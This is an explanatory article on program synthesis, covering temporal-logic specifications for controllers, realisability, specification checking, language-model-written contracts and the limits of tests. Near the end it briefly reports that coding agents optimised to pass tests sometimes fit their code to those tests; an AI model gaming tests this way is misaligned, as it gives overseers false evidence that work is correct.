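# Program synthesis from specifications: generating code from requirements or tests, and how far synthesised controllers can be trusted

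## What program synthesis is and how it differs from verification

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what the program must do. That statement may be a logical formula, a handful of examples or a request in ordinary English. The result may be a spreadsheet macro, a circuit that controls access to a shared data bus, or code that a language model writes from a prompt. In their survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh name two difficulties: users express their intent ambiguously, and the space of possible programs is enormous.

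Verification is better established than synthesis. It checks an existing program against the same kind of specification. The two techniques share much of their logic and many of their tools, but they differ greatly in how much effort they require and in what a user has to trust.

### Specifications, programs and tests

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to check a program against it, but it need not say how to do it. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, give the integer square root as an example: for a whole number n ≥ 0, find a whole number z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10 the only such z is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16, but the formula doesn't include a method for finding 3, which the program has to supply. The condition n ≥ 0 defines the permitted inputs, so the specification doesn't require anything of the program for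 n = −4.

A request in ordinary language is usually not yet a specification by this standard. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 (keep one copy of each number) or 1, 3, 4 (drop every number that occurs more than once). Both readings are reasonable, and someone has to choose between them before any checking can begin.

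The maximum of two integers will serve as a running example. Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, specify it like this:

max(x, y) ≥ x and max(x, y) ≥ y and (max(x, y) = x or max(x, y) = y)

A postcondition is a formula that must hold of a function's result when the function returns. This one fixes the answer for every pair of integers, and the program "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x" meets it. Without the part in brackets, it would be a partial specification, which leaves some behaviour open. A program that returns |x| + |y| would then pass, although it returns 8 instead of 5 for the inputs 3 and 5.

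A test is a single input and the output it should produce, such as "for 3 and 5, return 5". A finite set of tests is also a partial specification, since it leaves the output for every other input open. A program that always returns its second argument passes this test, and so does one that always returns 5. A proof, by contrast, covers every permitted input.

The formula φ(x, P(x)) means that the output of program P on input x satisfies the specification φ, where x stands for the whole input (for the maximum, a pair of numbers). Verification starts with both φ and P and decides whether φ(x, P(x)) holds for every permitted x. It produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the program breaks the specification. If a program meant to compute the maximum returns the sum instead, the inputs 1 and 1 are a counterexample, because the sum is 2, which is neither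 of them. Synthesis starts with only φ and looks for a P that would pass verification. In *Program Synthesis*, a set of university lectures, Torlak writes this problem as ∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x)), which means that there is a program P such that the specification holds for all inputs x. Verification covers only the part ∀x. φ(x, P(x)), for a given P.

Finding a program is harder than checking one, and *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) illustrates why with square roots. Multiplying a proposed root by itself is enough to check it, but finding a root requires an algorithm. The gap is wider for programs because the number of candidates grows so quickly with program length. The correct expression for the maximum has only six symbols, yet the small expression language that Alur and colleagues use has 768 integer-valued expressions of that size. Their prototype tools solved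 some benchmark problems in a few hundredths of a second and others not at all, and in every case the difficulty came from the number of possible functions, not from checking a candidate. Those benchmarks contained no loops, which make checking hard as well, so the finding can't be assumed to hold for all software.

### Programs that never stop

The maximum function reads its input, returns a result and stops. A controller is a program that runs indefinitely and responds to each input from its environment with an output. The environment is everything outside the controller that supplies those inputs, including people and physical processes.

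The standard small example is an arbiter, which shares one resource, say a memory bus, between two clients. At each step client 1 may send a request r1 and client 2 a request r2, and the arbiter replies with grants g1 and g2. There is no final result to judge, so the specification has to describe whole runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for doing that. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→):

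- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q, "until": q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it.

The arbiter's specification then takes three lines:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)
- G (r1 → F g1)
- G (r2 → F g2)

The arbiter must never grant the resource to both clients at once, and it must eventually answer every request. The first requirement is a safety property ("something bad never happens"). Any violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. The second is a liveness property ("something good eventually happens"). Only an infinite run can violate it, because however long a client has waited, its grant may still come.

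An engineer would verify an arbiter with a model checker, a tool that examines all runs of a finite system and returns a proof or a counterexample. For an arbiter that always gives client 1 priority, the counterexample is a run in which client 1 requests the resource at every step and client 2 waits forever. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes a simple arbiter that passes. It ignores the requests and grants the resource to the two clients in turn.

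Sometimes a controller can do its job only if the environment cooperates. In Pnueli's version of the arbiter, a client keeps the resource until it withdraws its request. If client 1 never withdraws, no arbiter can serve client 2, so his algorithm reports that no solution exists. The usual remedy is to add an assumption, here that clients eventually release what they hold. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes the common form of such specifications, in which all the guarantees about the controller must hold if all the assumptions about the environment hold. The specification therefore places no requirements on the controller in a run where an assumption fails.

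### A rule that only a clairvoyant could obey

Consider an arbiter with a single client and this rule:

G (g ↔ X r)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when", so the arbiter must give a grant exactly when a request will come at the next step. Many runs satisfy this rule, since shifting any sequence of requests one step earlier gives a correct sequence of grants. But no controller can obey it, because the environment can break the rule by withholding the next request after a grant, or by sending one when there was no grant. Piskac (2023), in *Program Synthesis*, uses this example in her lectures and labels it "clairvoyant".

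*Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, by Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, distinguishes three increasingly strict conditions on a specification. It is satisfiable if at least one run makes it true, universally satisfiable if every input sequence has some output sequence that satisfies it, and realisable if a controller can produce satisfying outputs as the inputs arrive, whatever the environment does. The clairvoyant rule, which depends on the next input, is universally satisfiable but not realisable. A controller can easily obey it with a look-ahead of one step, for instance when requests pass through a buffer on their way in.

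No program can implement an arbiter that must grant every request in the step it arrives but never grant both clients in the same step. Runs in which the clients never make requests in the same step can satisfy this specification. When both do, no output is correct, even if the program knows all future requests.

A function such as the maximum receives its whole input before it produces an output, so it doesn't have to allow for unknown future inputs. Manna and Waldinger could therefore treat synthesis as theorem proving. In their approach, one proves that a suitable output exists for every permitted input and extracts the program from the proof. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it contains a way to find the output. For controllers, Walukiewicz points out in *Synthesis with finite automata* that the existence of suitable outputs for every input sequence is necessary but not sufficient,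 because the controller must produce each output before it reads the next input. Engineers can also check the specification itself by testing whether it is realisable before they generate any code.

### What finding costs

For LTL specifications, synthesis is harder than model checking. Model checking is PSPACE-complete (Demri and Schnoebelen, 2002, *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*), while synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the known methods for the hardest of them can take exponential time. 2EXPTIME allows a running time of two to the power of two to the power of a polynomial. The second exponent makes this bound grow very quickly, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, but 2 to the power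 of a thousand has about 300 digits.

The gap in worst-case complexity between LTL synthesis and LTL verification is proven, whereas many famous gaps in complexity theory are only conjectured. Some problems in 2EXPTIME need doubly exponential time, while every problem in PSPACE can be solved in singly exponential time. No future algorithm can therefore avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case of LTL synthesis.

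The second exponent has the same origin as the clairvoyant's problem. A model checker translates the negation of the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step, and then looks for a run of the system that the automaton accepts. The automaton may be nondeterministic, so it can guess how the run will continue, and the model checker can search for a guess that works. The translation adds one exponential in the length of the formula, and *Reactive Synthesis* explains that this is enough to check a given implementation. A controller cannot rely on guesses, because it must give the same outputs in two possible futures until their inputs differ. The classical method therefore first makes the automaton deterministic, which adds the second exponential.

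A model checker typically checks a large system against a short formula. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states in the system and exponentially only with the length of the formula. The system may still have far too many states, but engineers have coped with that problem for decades. A synthesiser has no system to start from, so all the computational difficulty comes from the formula.

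Defenders of synthesis argue that its worst-case complexity merely reflects the size of the systems that very compact temporal formulas describe. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, in *Synthesis of succinct systems*, find this argument slightly biased because it measures a system by counting its states. Synthesis can work on small cases. Tripakis (2019), in *Controller and Program Synthesis*, describes a controller for an aircraft's electrical power system that took about a week to design by hand, before verification. From roughly 40 lines of LTL, a synthesis tool produced a controller with about 40 states, as some 3,000 lines of Matlab code. He nonetheless judged that controller synthesis had not caught on in practice, partly because of its complexity and the state of the tools. Restricting the form of the formula greatly reduces the computation time. For the class that Bloem and colleagues study,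 it is only quadratic in the number of states.

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957. Büchi and Landweber solved it in principle in 1969 by treating it as a game between the system and its environment, but their method began with a translation whose complexity outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. Manna and Waldinger (1980) published the journal version of their proof-based approach to synthesising programs that terminate. Around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each concluded that a temporal specification is realisable whenever it is satisfiable, but Pnueli recalls that the resulting arbiters worked only if the environment fully cooperated. Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) treated the environment as an adversary. The doubly exponential bound from this work discouraged research for a long time, until practical algorithms revived the subject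 in the 2000s. Language models, by contrast, produce a plausible program, often without any specification φ to check it against. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex could write syntactically correct code from an English prompt, mostly as a kind of autocomplete. By March 2026, Lahiri reports, coding agents were writing, testing and debugging entire features, and some developers accepted the result with little or no review.

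### Where the mistakes go

Writing both a program and its specification can expose mistakes in either, although it seems like wasted effort if the specification already determines what the program must do. Piskac sums up this argument for synthesis with the slogan "Don't do same thing twice!" In verification, one person writes the program P and somebody, ideally somebody else, writes the specification φ. If the author of φ mistakenly requires the maximum to be at most x, the correct program fails the check, and someone investigates and finds the mistake. A mistake in P is found the same way.

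This protection is imperfect. People who share a misunderstanding will write it into both the program and the specification. Omissions in φ also cause no mismatch, because a correct program still satisfies a specification that is too weak. But the program then has a good chance of being right anyway, because whoever wrote it was trying to compute the maximum, whether or not φ required it.

In synthesis, φ is the only record of the intended behaviour. The program satisfies φ by construction, so their agreement is no evidence that φ is correct. Some mistakes still surface, because the tool will find no program if φ contradicts itself or requires knowledge of future inputs. Omitting a requirement, however, admits more programs and makes the search easier. For example, |x| + |y| can then pass as the maximum of x and y, and the arbiter's three-line specification allows a device that never reads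 the requests. Walukiewicz gives a simpler example, in which the output must contain only finitely many 1s if the input contains infinitely many. A device that always outputs 0 satisfies this specification. He warns that specifications which are not accurate enough are very likely to produce "strange" solutions.

Such gaps are easy to miss. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers labelled as "strong" a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to include all the common elements, so the empty list always satisfied it. A programmer writing the function by hand would have passed verification and probably delivered working code, but a synthesiser could have produced a program that always returns the empty list, along with a valid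 proof. Using a language model to write both the specification and the code does not fully restore the second record either, since the same misreading of the prompt can end up in both.

Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, so whether synthesis makes software more trustworthy depends on how well people can read specifications. According to Torlak, synthesis improves correctness when the specification φ is easier to verify than the program P. That is doubtful for the maximum of two numbers, where the formula is longer than the program. It is much more plausible for the aircraft controller, because an engineer can check 40 lines of LTL against the English requirements one by one but would struggle to do the same with 3,000 lines of Matlab.

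## Writing a specification and checking it before generating code

Only a person can confirm that a specification matches what was intended. Tools can still find many mistakes in it before any code exists, and which mistakes they can find depends partly on the form of the specification.

### Four forms of specification

A contract suits a function that reads its whole input, returns a result and stops. It consists of a precondition (a formula that defines the permitted inputs) and a postcondition. A contract for the maximum of two integers needs no precondition, because every pair of integers has a maximum. For the smallest element of a list, the precondition must exclude the empty list, which has no smallest element. Contracts relate the start of a call to its end, so they are a poor fit for a machine that must answer every alarm or must never run two motors at once.

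Temporal logic, the usual form for controller specifications, can express both of those requirements. In *Spectra*, Maoz and Ringert (2019) describe a language that separates assumptions from guarantees and builds on three kinds of statement: about the initial state, about every step, and about what must happen infinitely often. In their example, a Lego forklift robot, one assumption is that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the motors are still, and one guarantee is that the robot stops whenever the emergency switch is on. They also wanted the robot to keep delivering cargo forever, but obstacles could block it permanently, so the final formula allows being blocked in place of a delivery.

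A programmer who already knows the outline of a solution can write a program with holes for the tool to fill. For the maximum of x and y, the outline might be "if ?? then y, otherwise x", and the tool can fill the hole with x ≤ y or x < y. The outline shrinks the search and leaves the tool to work out details that people easily get wrong, such as loop bounds and constants. But it restricts only the program's shape, so a postcondition or a set of tests is still needed to determine which filling is correct. If the outline is wrong, for example because it has y in both branches, no filling is correct.

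Most requirements begin in ordinary language, which suits people who know what a system is for but can't read logic. The forklift's specification started as five English sentences, including "Do not run into obstacles." Someone has to translate these sentences into one of the other forms before a logical tool can check them.

### One arbiter, three specifications

The three-line specification from the previous section requires an arbiter never to grant both clients at once and to answer every request eventually. The alternating arbiter meets it, even though it ignores the requests. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) presents a more sensible arbiter alongside it, which also meets the specification. This one grants on request and serves client 1 first when both clients make requests together. The specification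 doesn't say which client should go first, so the synthesis tool had to choose an order.

A designer who wants to prevent unrequested grants has to strengthen the specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the two response lines with G (r1 ↔ F g1) and G (r2 ↔ F g2), so that a client requests exactly when it will eventually get a grant. Taken literally, this is unrealisable. If client 1 makes no request at the first step, the formula forbids every later grant to client 1, so a request at the second step can never be granted. The formula appears in a survey of specification mistakes by two specialists, which suggests how easy it is to write plausible temporal logic that is wrong.

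A more direct repair keeps the three lines and adds two:

- G (g1 → r1)
- G (g2 → r2)

The arbiter may now grant the resource only to a client that is requesting it at that step. No controller can meet all five lines. Suppose both clients request at the first step and never again. The arbiter can serve only one of them at that step. The other has withdrawn its request by the second step, so the new lines forbid any grant to it from then on, but the old lines still require one.

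Realisability returns with an assumption that a request stays up until the arbiter grants it:

- G ((r1 ∧ ¬g1) → X r1)
- G ((r2 ∧ ¬g2) → X r2)

A suitable controller grants a lone request immediately and, when both clients send requests, serves the one it did not serve last, so no client waits more than one step. But this guarantee now depends on the clients' behaviour. A client that withdraws its request after one step may never receive a grant, even though the controller still meets its specification.

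The damage can spread beyond that client. In the common form of specification described earlier, a single early withdrawal releases the arbiter from all its guarantees, including the ban on double grants. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter reading, used by the synthesis tool Slugs, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its initial and safety assumptions. Under that reading, the ban on double grants holds until the first early withdrawal and then lapses.

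The designer could weaken the guarantee instead. The line G (r1 → F (g1 ∨ ¬r1)) requires that every request end in a grant or a withdrawal. With this line and the matching one for client 2, the same controller meets the specification without any assumption, and the ban on double grants covers every run. However, the specification then explicitly allows the arbiter to lose short requests. The assumption is reasonable when the same team designs the clients, because the team can verify it in their code, but the weaker guarantee is safer for unknown clients.

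### Learning from the environment's winning plan

If a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing inputs that makes every controller violate the specification. In the five-line arbiter example, both clients request once and then never again. This works whatever the arbiter does, so the counterstrategy can be written as a fixed sequence of inputs, called a "countertrace".

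Other environment plans have to react to what the arbiter does. Suppose the designer deletes G (g1 → r1) and keeps only the rule against unrequested grants to client 2. The specification is still unrealisable, but no fixed sequence of inputs now defeats every arbiter, because one that knew the future could always serve both clients. The environment instead has client 1 request once and keeps client 2 requesting through the step when the arbiter grants client 1. After that, neither client makes a request. If the arbiter never grants client 1, client 1's request goes unanswered. If it does, client 2's request at that step goes unanswered.

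Both plans depend on withdrawing a request before the arbiter has served it, which the specification does not account for. Counterstrategies for larger specifications can be too complex to read in this way. Kress-Gazit and Torfah survey several aids, including the unrealisable core, a part of the specification that is unrealisable on its own. The five-line arbiter specification has two smallest cores, each containing the original three lines and one of the two new ones, so deleting a single new line resolves only one of the conflicts.

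Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, derive candidate assumptions from the counterstrategy automatically:

1. The algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph and finds statements that hold on every run through it. These have three forms: the run eventually visits certain states, it eventually stays within certain states forever, or it eventually visits certain states and moves straight on to certain others.
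2. It replaces each state with the values of the environment's signals in that state. The user chooses which signals to include.
3. It negates each statement. An environment that obeys the negation can no longer follow the plan, so each negation is a candidate assumption.
4. It discards candidates that contradict the existing assumptions, adds one of the others and tests whether the specification has become realisable. If not, it computes a new counterstrategy and repeats the process up to a depth that the user sets.

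The plan against the five-line arbiter has two states, one in which both clients request and one in which neither does. Worked by hand, the method gives these candidates among others:

- "Eventually both clients request at once" becomes G ¬(r1 ∧ r2), so the clients never request at once.
- "Eventually all requests stop for good" becomes G F (r1 ∨ r2), so requests never stop for good.
- If the user includes only client 1's signal, "eventually client 1 requests" becomes G ¬r1, so client 1 never requests.

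The first and last candidate assumptions make the specification realisable, but neither is useful. Independent clients will sometimes make requests at the same time, and an arbiter has no conflicts to resolve if its first client never makes a request. The middle candidate is harmless but doesn't make the specification realisable, because the environment can keep requesting for whichever client the arbiter has just served. The sensible assumption is that a request stays up until it is granted. The basic algorithm can't produce this assumption because it uses only the environment's signals, and grants are outputs of the controller, but an appendix extends the algorithm to outputs.

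Results on real designs are similarly mixed. Alur and colleagues took a specification for a widely used on-chip bus and deleted its assumption that the receiving devices are ready infinitely often. Their algorithm recovered exactly that assumption from a counterstrategy with five states, but it also proposed one that would require a device that sends requests to stay silent from the second step on. In a second example, a lift had to visit all three floors infinitely often but could move up only while someone was pressing a button. The environment won by never pressing one. The algorithm proposed two alternative assumptions: people press a button infinitely often, or a request follows every idle step. Synthesis succeeds with either, but the first holds for as long as the building stays in use, whereas any quiet minute would violate the second.

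Synthesis therefore cannot show whether an assumption is true. An engineer who adds an assumption to make synthesis succeed has no evidence for it yet, so somebody has to check it against the data sheet, the clients' code or records of how people use the system. Kress-Gazit and Torfah also recommend monitors that report broken assumptions during simulation or operation.

### Four checks, in order

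The easiest check is to test whether the specification is consistent, meaning that some behaviour satisfies the guarantees and some environment satisfies the assumptions. Contradictory guarantees do little harm, because no program can result from them. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because no environment can meet them, so the specification requires nothing of the controller and synthesis succeeds trivially. The assumptions therefore need to be tested separately.

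The next step is to check realisability, which means checking whether any controller could meet the specification however the environment behaves within the stated assumptions. If none could, the check can produce a counterstrategy, which shows how the environment can force a violation and helps the writer find the fault in the specification. For a function, the corresponding check is whether every permitted input has an acceptable output. A specification for finding the smallest element of a list fails this check if it omits the precondition that the list is not empty.

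The third check is for vacuity, which means that some part of the specification places no constraint on the code. In contracts, the crude cases are a precondition that is always false and a postcondition that is always true. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked for both in 7,081 contracts that language models had written and that Verus, a Rust verifier, had accepted together with their code. The check flagged 104, about 1.5%, so outright vacuity is rare.

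Controllers can satisfy a specification vacuously in a subtler way. The alternating arbiter grants each client infinitely often, whether or not it makes requests, which is a stronger property than answering each request. A tool that detects this can report that r1 and r2 had no influence on the result. A related test flips a single output in a single state of a trial controller. If the modified controller still satisfies the specification, the specification didn't determine that output, and the designer may want to add a rule about it.

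The last check asks whether the specification rejects outputs that everyone knows to be wrong. Sorting is the standard example. A specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts the empty list, since an empty list has no elements out of order. A program that always returns the empty list therefore passes, and a tool that tries short programs first would find it early. The complete contract in *Loop invariants* (2012) also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with each element occurring as many times as before. Weaker repairs leave gaps, as a few outputs for the input 2, 1, 2 show:

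| Requirement on the output | Empty list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, same length | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, same length, same set of values | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| In order, a permutation of the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Only 1, 2, 2 is correct. Each bad output exposes a different omission. Wang and colleagues found that this matters when they altered correct contracts in known ways and tested whether a prepared set of good and bad cases would reveal the change. The cases exposed 334 of 415 weakened postconditions. Many of the misses occurred because the bad cases also broke another condition, so the weakened contract still rejected them. In one task, the researchers deleted the condition N > 0, but every bad input also broke the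 condition that the array has length N. They advise choosing bad cases that each violate a different requirement.

The same check should include known good cases, because a specification can also be too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a contract that a language model wrote for a function that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. For a lower-case letter, the postcondition requires only that the result be a capital from A to Z, so it would accept Q for b. The precondition is too strict because it excludes characters such as "+", which the function should handle. A verifier still accepted the code with this contract.

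Such lists contain only the mistakes that someone has thought of. Maoz and Ringert's forklift controller met its specification but lifted cargo when it had already lifted some, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. They added the missing guarantee afterwards.

### When a language model writes the contract

Models now write many specifications themselves, and omissions like the one in the sorting example are common. One contract in VerusEval was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. It specified the length of the result but didn't require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1], [2] and [3], it would accept [9]. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a task about pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that only ruled out pairs where both numbers are even, so it accepts 3 and 6, which share the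 factor 3.

How often this happens depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues combined the vacuity check, the good and bad cases and a logical comparison with a reference contract, and only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three. For more than half of those that didn't, the only evidence was that Verus had failed to prove some part of the equivalence, which doesn't establish a difference. Roughly a quarter of all accepted contracts had a concrete failure or were proved vacuous. The study dates from October 2026 but mostly used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

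In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (September 2026), Qian, Dong and colleagues tested four newer models, each of which wrote a specification and then a program for 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, 71% of the programs passed verification against the model's own specification, but only 44% passed with a specification that covered every listed requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the second measure, at about 60%. In a typical omission, a function should return x if a flag is set and y otherwise, but the specification covered only the case with the flag set. Having the models list the individual requirements before writing any formula raised average coverage from 72% to 78%.

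Researchers have tried several ways to expose weak postconditions automatically. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) runs defective implementations and counts how many of them a postcondition rejects. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds test assertions to the program and has the verifier prove them. The verifier checks a call using only the function's contract, so it can't prove that the call returns the expected value if the postcondition is too weak to determine that value. In a few of the paper's 110 programs, the postcondition was too strong or the precondition too weak, and the useful tests were assertions that the verifier should fail to prove. Using these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four affected contracts.

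### From ordinary language to temporal logic

Temporal formulas are harder for most people to read than contracts, so translation errors are harder to spot. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real documents to six models from 2025, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2.

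Length was a poor guide to difficulty. All the models succeeded every time on a requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several conditions held, because its clauses map neatly onto "if … then" and "until". They did worst, at 17%, on a short sentence that permits a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT-5 mini's formula, slightly simplified, was:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

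In automatic mode (a), if neither special condition (e or h) holds, the override is permitted (p) at the next step. The formula doesn't forbid the override when a special condition holds. When e holds, for example, the "if" part is false, so the whole implication is true whether or not the system permits the override. Adding a line such as G ((e ∨ h) → X ¬p) would forbid it. Checking the formula against a known bad run, with an override during a special condition, would have exposed the gap.

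An intermediate step may help with such sentences. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a model breaks each requirement into a tree of smaller parts, which then yields the formula. The paper reports 88.4% accuracy on industrial requirements, but this figure isn't comparable with Newcomb and Ochoa's because the sentences were different.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) replaced human judgement with a mechanical test. In this experiment from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 hand-written descriptions of hardware controllers into a temporal specification format, with up to three attempts at correct syntax. A tool then compared each result with a reference specification. The averages over three runs were:

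| Outcome | Translations out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the reference | 8.7 |
| Still syntactically invalid | 12.7 |
| No answer within 30 minutes | 26.3 |

The comparison gave a result in only 18 cases, which were about evenly split. There were many timeouts because the descriptions came from deliberately hard benchmarks with large numbers of clients.

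A formula can also differ from the reference and still be a correct translation. In one description, a detector may raise its output only "after all clients have set their respective input". The reference allows the output in the same step as the last client's input. A translator who takes "after" to mean a later step will write a stricter formula, and a tool can prove that it differs from the reference. But the English permits that reading, and every circuit that meets the stricter formula also meets the reference.

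Sometimes the reference is wrong. In VerusEval, 11 model-written contracts for the smallest element of an array all failed the comparison with the reference. They required the result to be an element of the array, but the reference did not. After Wang and colleagues repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it. The team reviewed 61 suspicious references in all and found likely defects in 36.

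Syntax errors in a specification are an equally unreliable sign of whether the circuit will be correct. Gemini produced correct circuits from several of its own invalid translations. Repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning, because the model focused on producing text the parser would accept. *Natural Synthesis* therefore generated its circuits from the first attempts, errors included. On average, 30 of the 57 circuits met the reference specification. About eight more passed model checking against the model's own translation but not against the reference, so an engineer without a reference would have seen only a successful proof.

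Gemini did slightly better, with 31.7 correct circuits, when it worked directly from the English, so translating the English into temporal logic first did not improve the designs in this experiment. But a model checker needs a formal specification to check a circuit against, and without one an engineer can't discover before generation that "after" has two meanings.

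## Using tests and examples as the specification

Programmers write tests far more often than formulas, and a code generator can work directly from tests. Tests specify only part of a function's behaviour, and for a small enough function one can count exactly how much they leave unspecified.

### What the tests leave open

A function from one byte to one byte has 256 possible inputs, each with 256 possible outputs, so there are 256²⁵⁶ such functions, a number with 617 digits. Each test on a new input fixes one output and divides the number of candidates by 256, so 256^(256−k) candidates remain after k tests. A hundred tests would be a generous suite for such a small function, but they would still leave a 376-digit number of candidates.

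Among the functions from one byte to one byte that pass the tests, each of the 256 possible outputs occurs equally often for any untested input, so the tests alone give no reason to expect one output over another. Testing all 256 inputs would identify the function and is easy to do. But a function that returns the maximum of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

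When several programs pass the tests, whatever chooses among them supplies the rest of the specification. Suppose a function must return a byte, and the tests require 2 for input 1, 4 for input 2 and 20 for input 10. A program that doubles its input and keeps only the last eight bits passes, and so does one that doubles its input and caps the result at 255. For input 200, the double is 400, which doesn't fit in a byte, so the first program returns 144 and the second returns 255. A tool that looks for the shortest program will pick whichever version is shorter in its language. A restricted language may contain only one of them, and a language model will tend to write the version that was more common in its training data. These are often good guesses, since people mostly want simple and common functions, but the tests do not support them.

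### Spreadsheets, where the user sees the result

Programming by example relies on such guesses, and it works well in spreadsheets. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the system behind FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types the desired output for a row or two, and the tool finds a program that fills in the rest.

His opening case comes from a help forum, where a user wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0000 from longer strings. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a row without a bracket. The second located the number by the first hyphen in the cell, which failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????, where ? stands for any character, and the user was satisfied. A program that accepted only digits in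 those positions, or one that required the number to start with 865, would be a different function but would give the same output as the third on every row of her sheet, so she had no reason to prefer one over another.

FlashFill searches a small language that can extract substrings, join them, repeat a step and choose between cases. Even in such restricted languages, up to 10²⁰ programs may fit the user's examples, according to Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, so the way the tool ranks them matters a great deal. FlashFill needed an average of 4.18 examples per task when it preferred the shortest program, but only 1.44 when it used a ranking learned from earlier tasks. With the learned ranking, one example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

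The prototype also runs the remaining programs on every row and highlights the cells where their outputs differ, so the user can correct them. It doesn't have to narrow the programs down to one function, because they only need to agree on the rows in the sheet.

That makes the program poorly suited to reuse. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to total the visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures" from weekly statistics. The tool produced a program that counted a page if its address contained at least six slashes. The results were correct because this happened to be true of the picture pages and no others. If someone later added a page at /um/people/sumitg/pubs/2012/talk.html, the program would count it as a picture page.

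Users also have to check the results. Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), quote the Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned that FlashFill can lead to "lots of bad data" because exceptions are easy to overlook. In their user study on extracting data from text files, participants made significantly fewer errors when the tool asked them about inputs for which the candidate programs gave different outputs. Browsing the candidates in plain English also helped, and neither aid slowed participants down.

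### Patches that pass and are wrong

Nobody inspects every output of a video library, so large software projects rely on test suites, rather than users, to check the code. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, tested how well this works using 212 small changes, mostly bug fixes, from the history of eight open-source C projects. They had three language models write each change from its original description, then ran the projects' test suites and compared every patch by hand with the human version.

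GPT-4o's patches passed the test suite in 124 of the 143 runs that compiled, but the researchers judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct. Only 60 of the correct patches were in the seven projects that have a test suite, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches must have been wrong. The gap between passing the tests and being correct was widest in FFmpeg, a library for processing audio and video, where all 56 runs passed but only 10 of 75 patches were correct.

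Bug fixes often come without a new test for the bug. If the existing suite passed while the bug was present, it will also pass a patch that does nothing, and eight of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches left the code unchanged. Current agents probably produce far fewer wrong patches, since the models in this study were old or small by late 2026 and each had one attempt with no feedback, but the suites would miss the same errors from any model.

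### What a clean record supports

Under the right conditions, passing tests support a claim about untested inputs. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about e⁻³, or 5%, when p is 3/n, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore say that n clean runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.1%.

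The bound has four conditions:

- The inputs are a random sample of those the program will meet in use.
- The runs are independent of each other.
- Someone or something notices every failure.
- The program stays the same afterwards.

Hand-written test suites fail the first condition because programmers pick inputs where they expect trouble. This is a good way to find bugs, but a failure rate can't be inferred from 3,000 such tests. The bound also requires tests held out from the generator, because if it had access to them while writing the code, it may have fitted the code to them, as agents optimised to pass tests sometimes do.

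The bound doesn't hold against an attacker, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. For example, a login check might wrongly accept one particular 32-bit number. Random inputs would hit that number about once in four billion runs. The check would almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, or even a million, but an attacker who found the number could get in every time.

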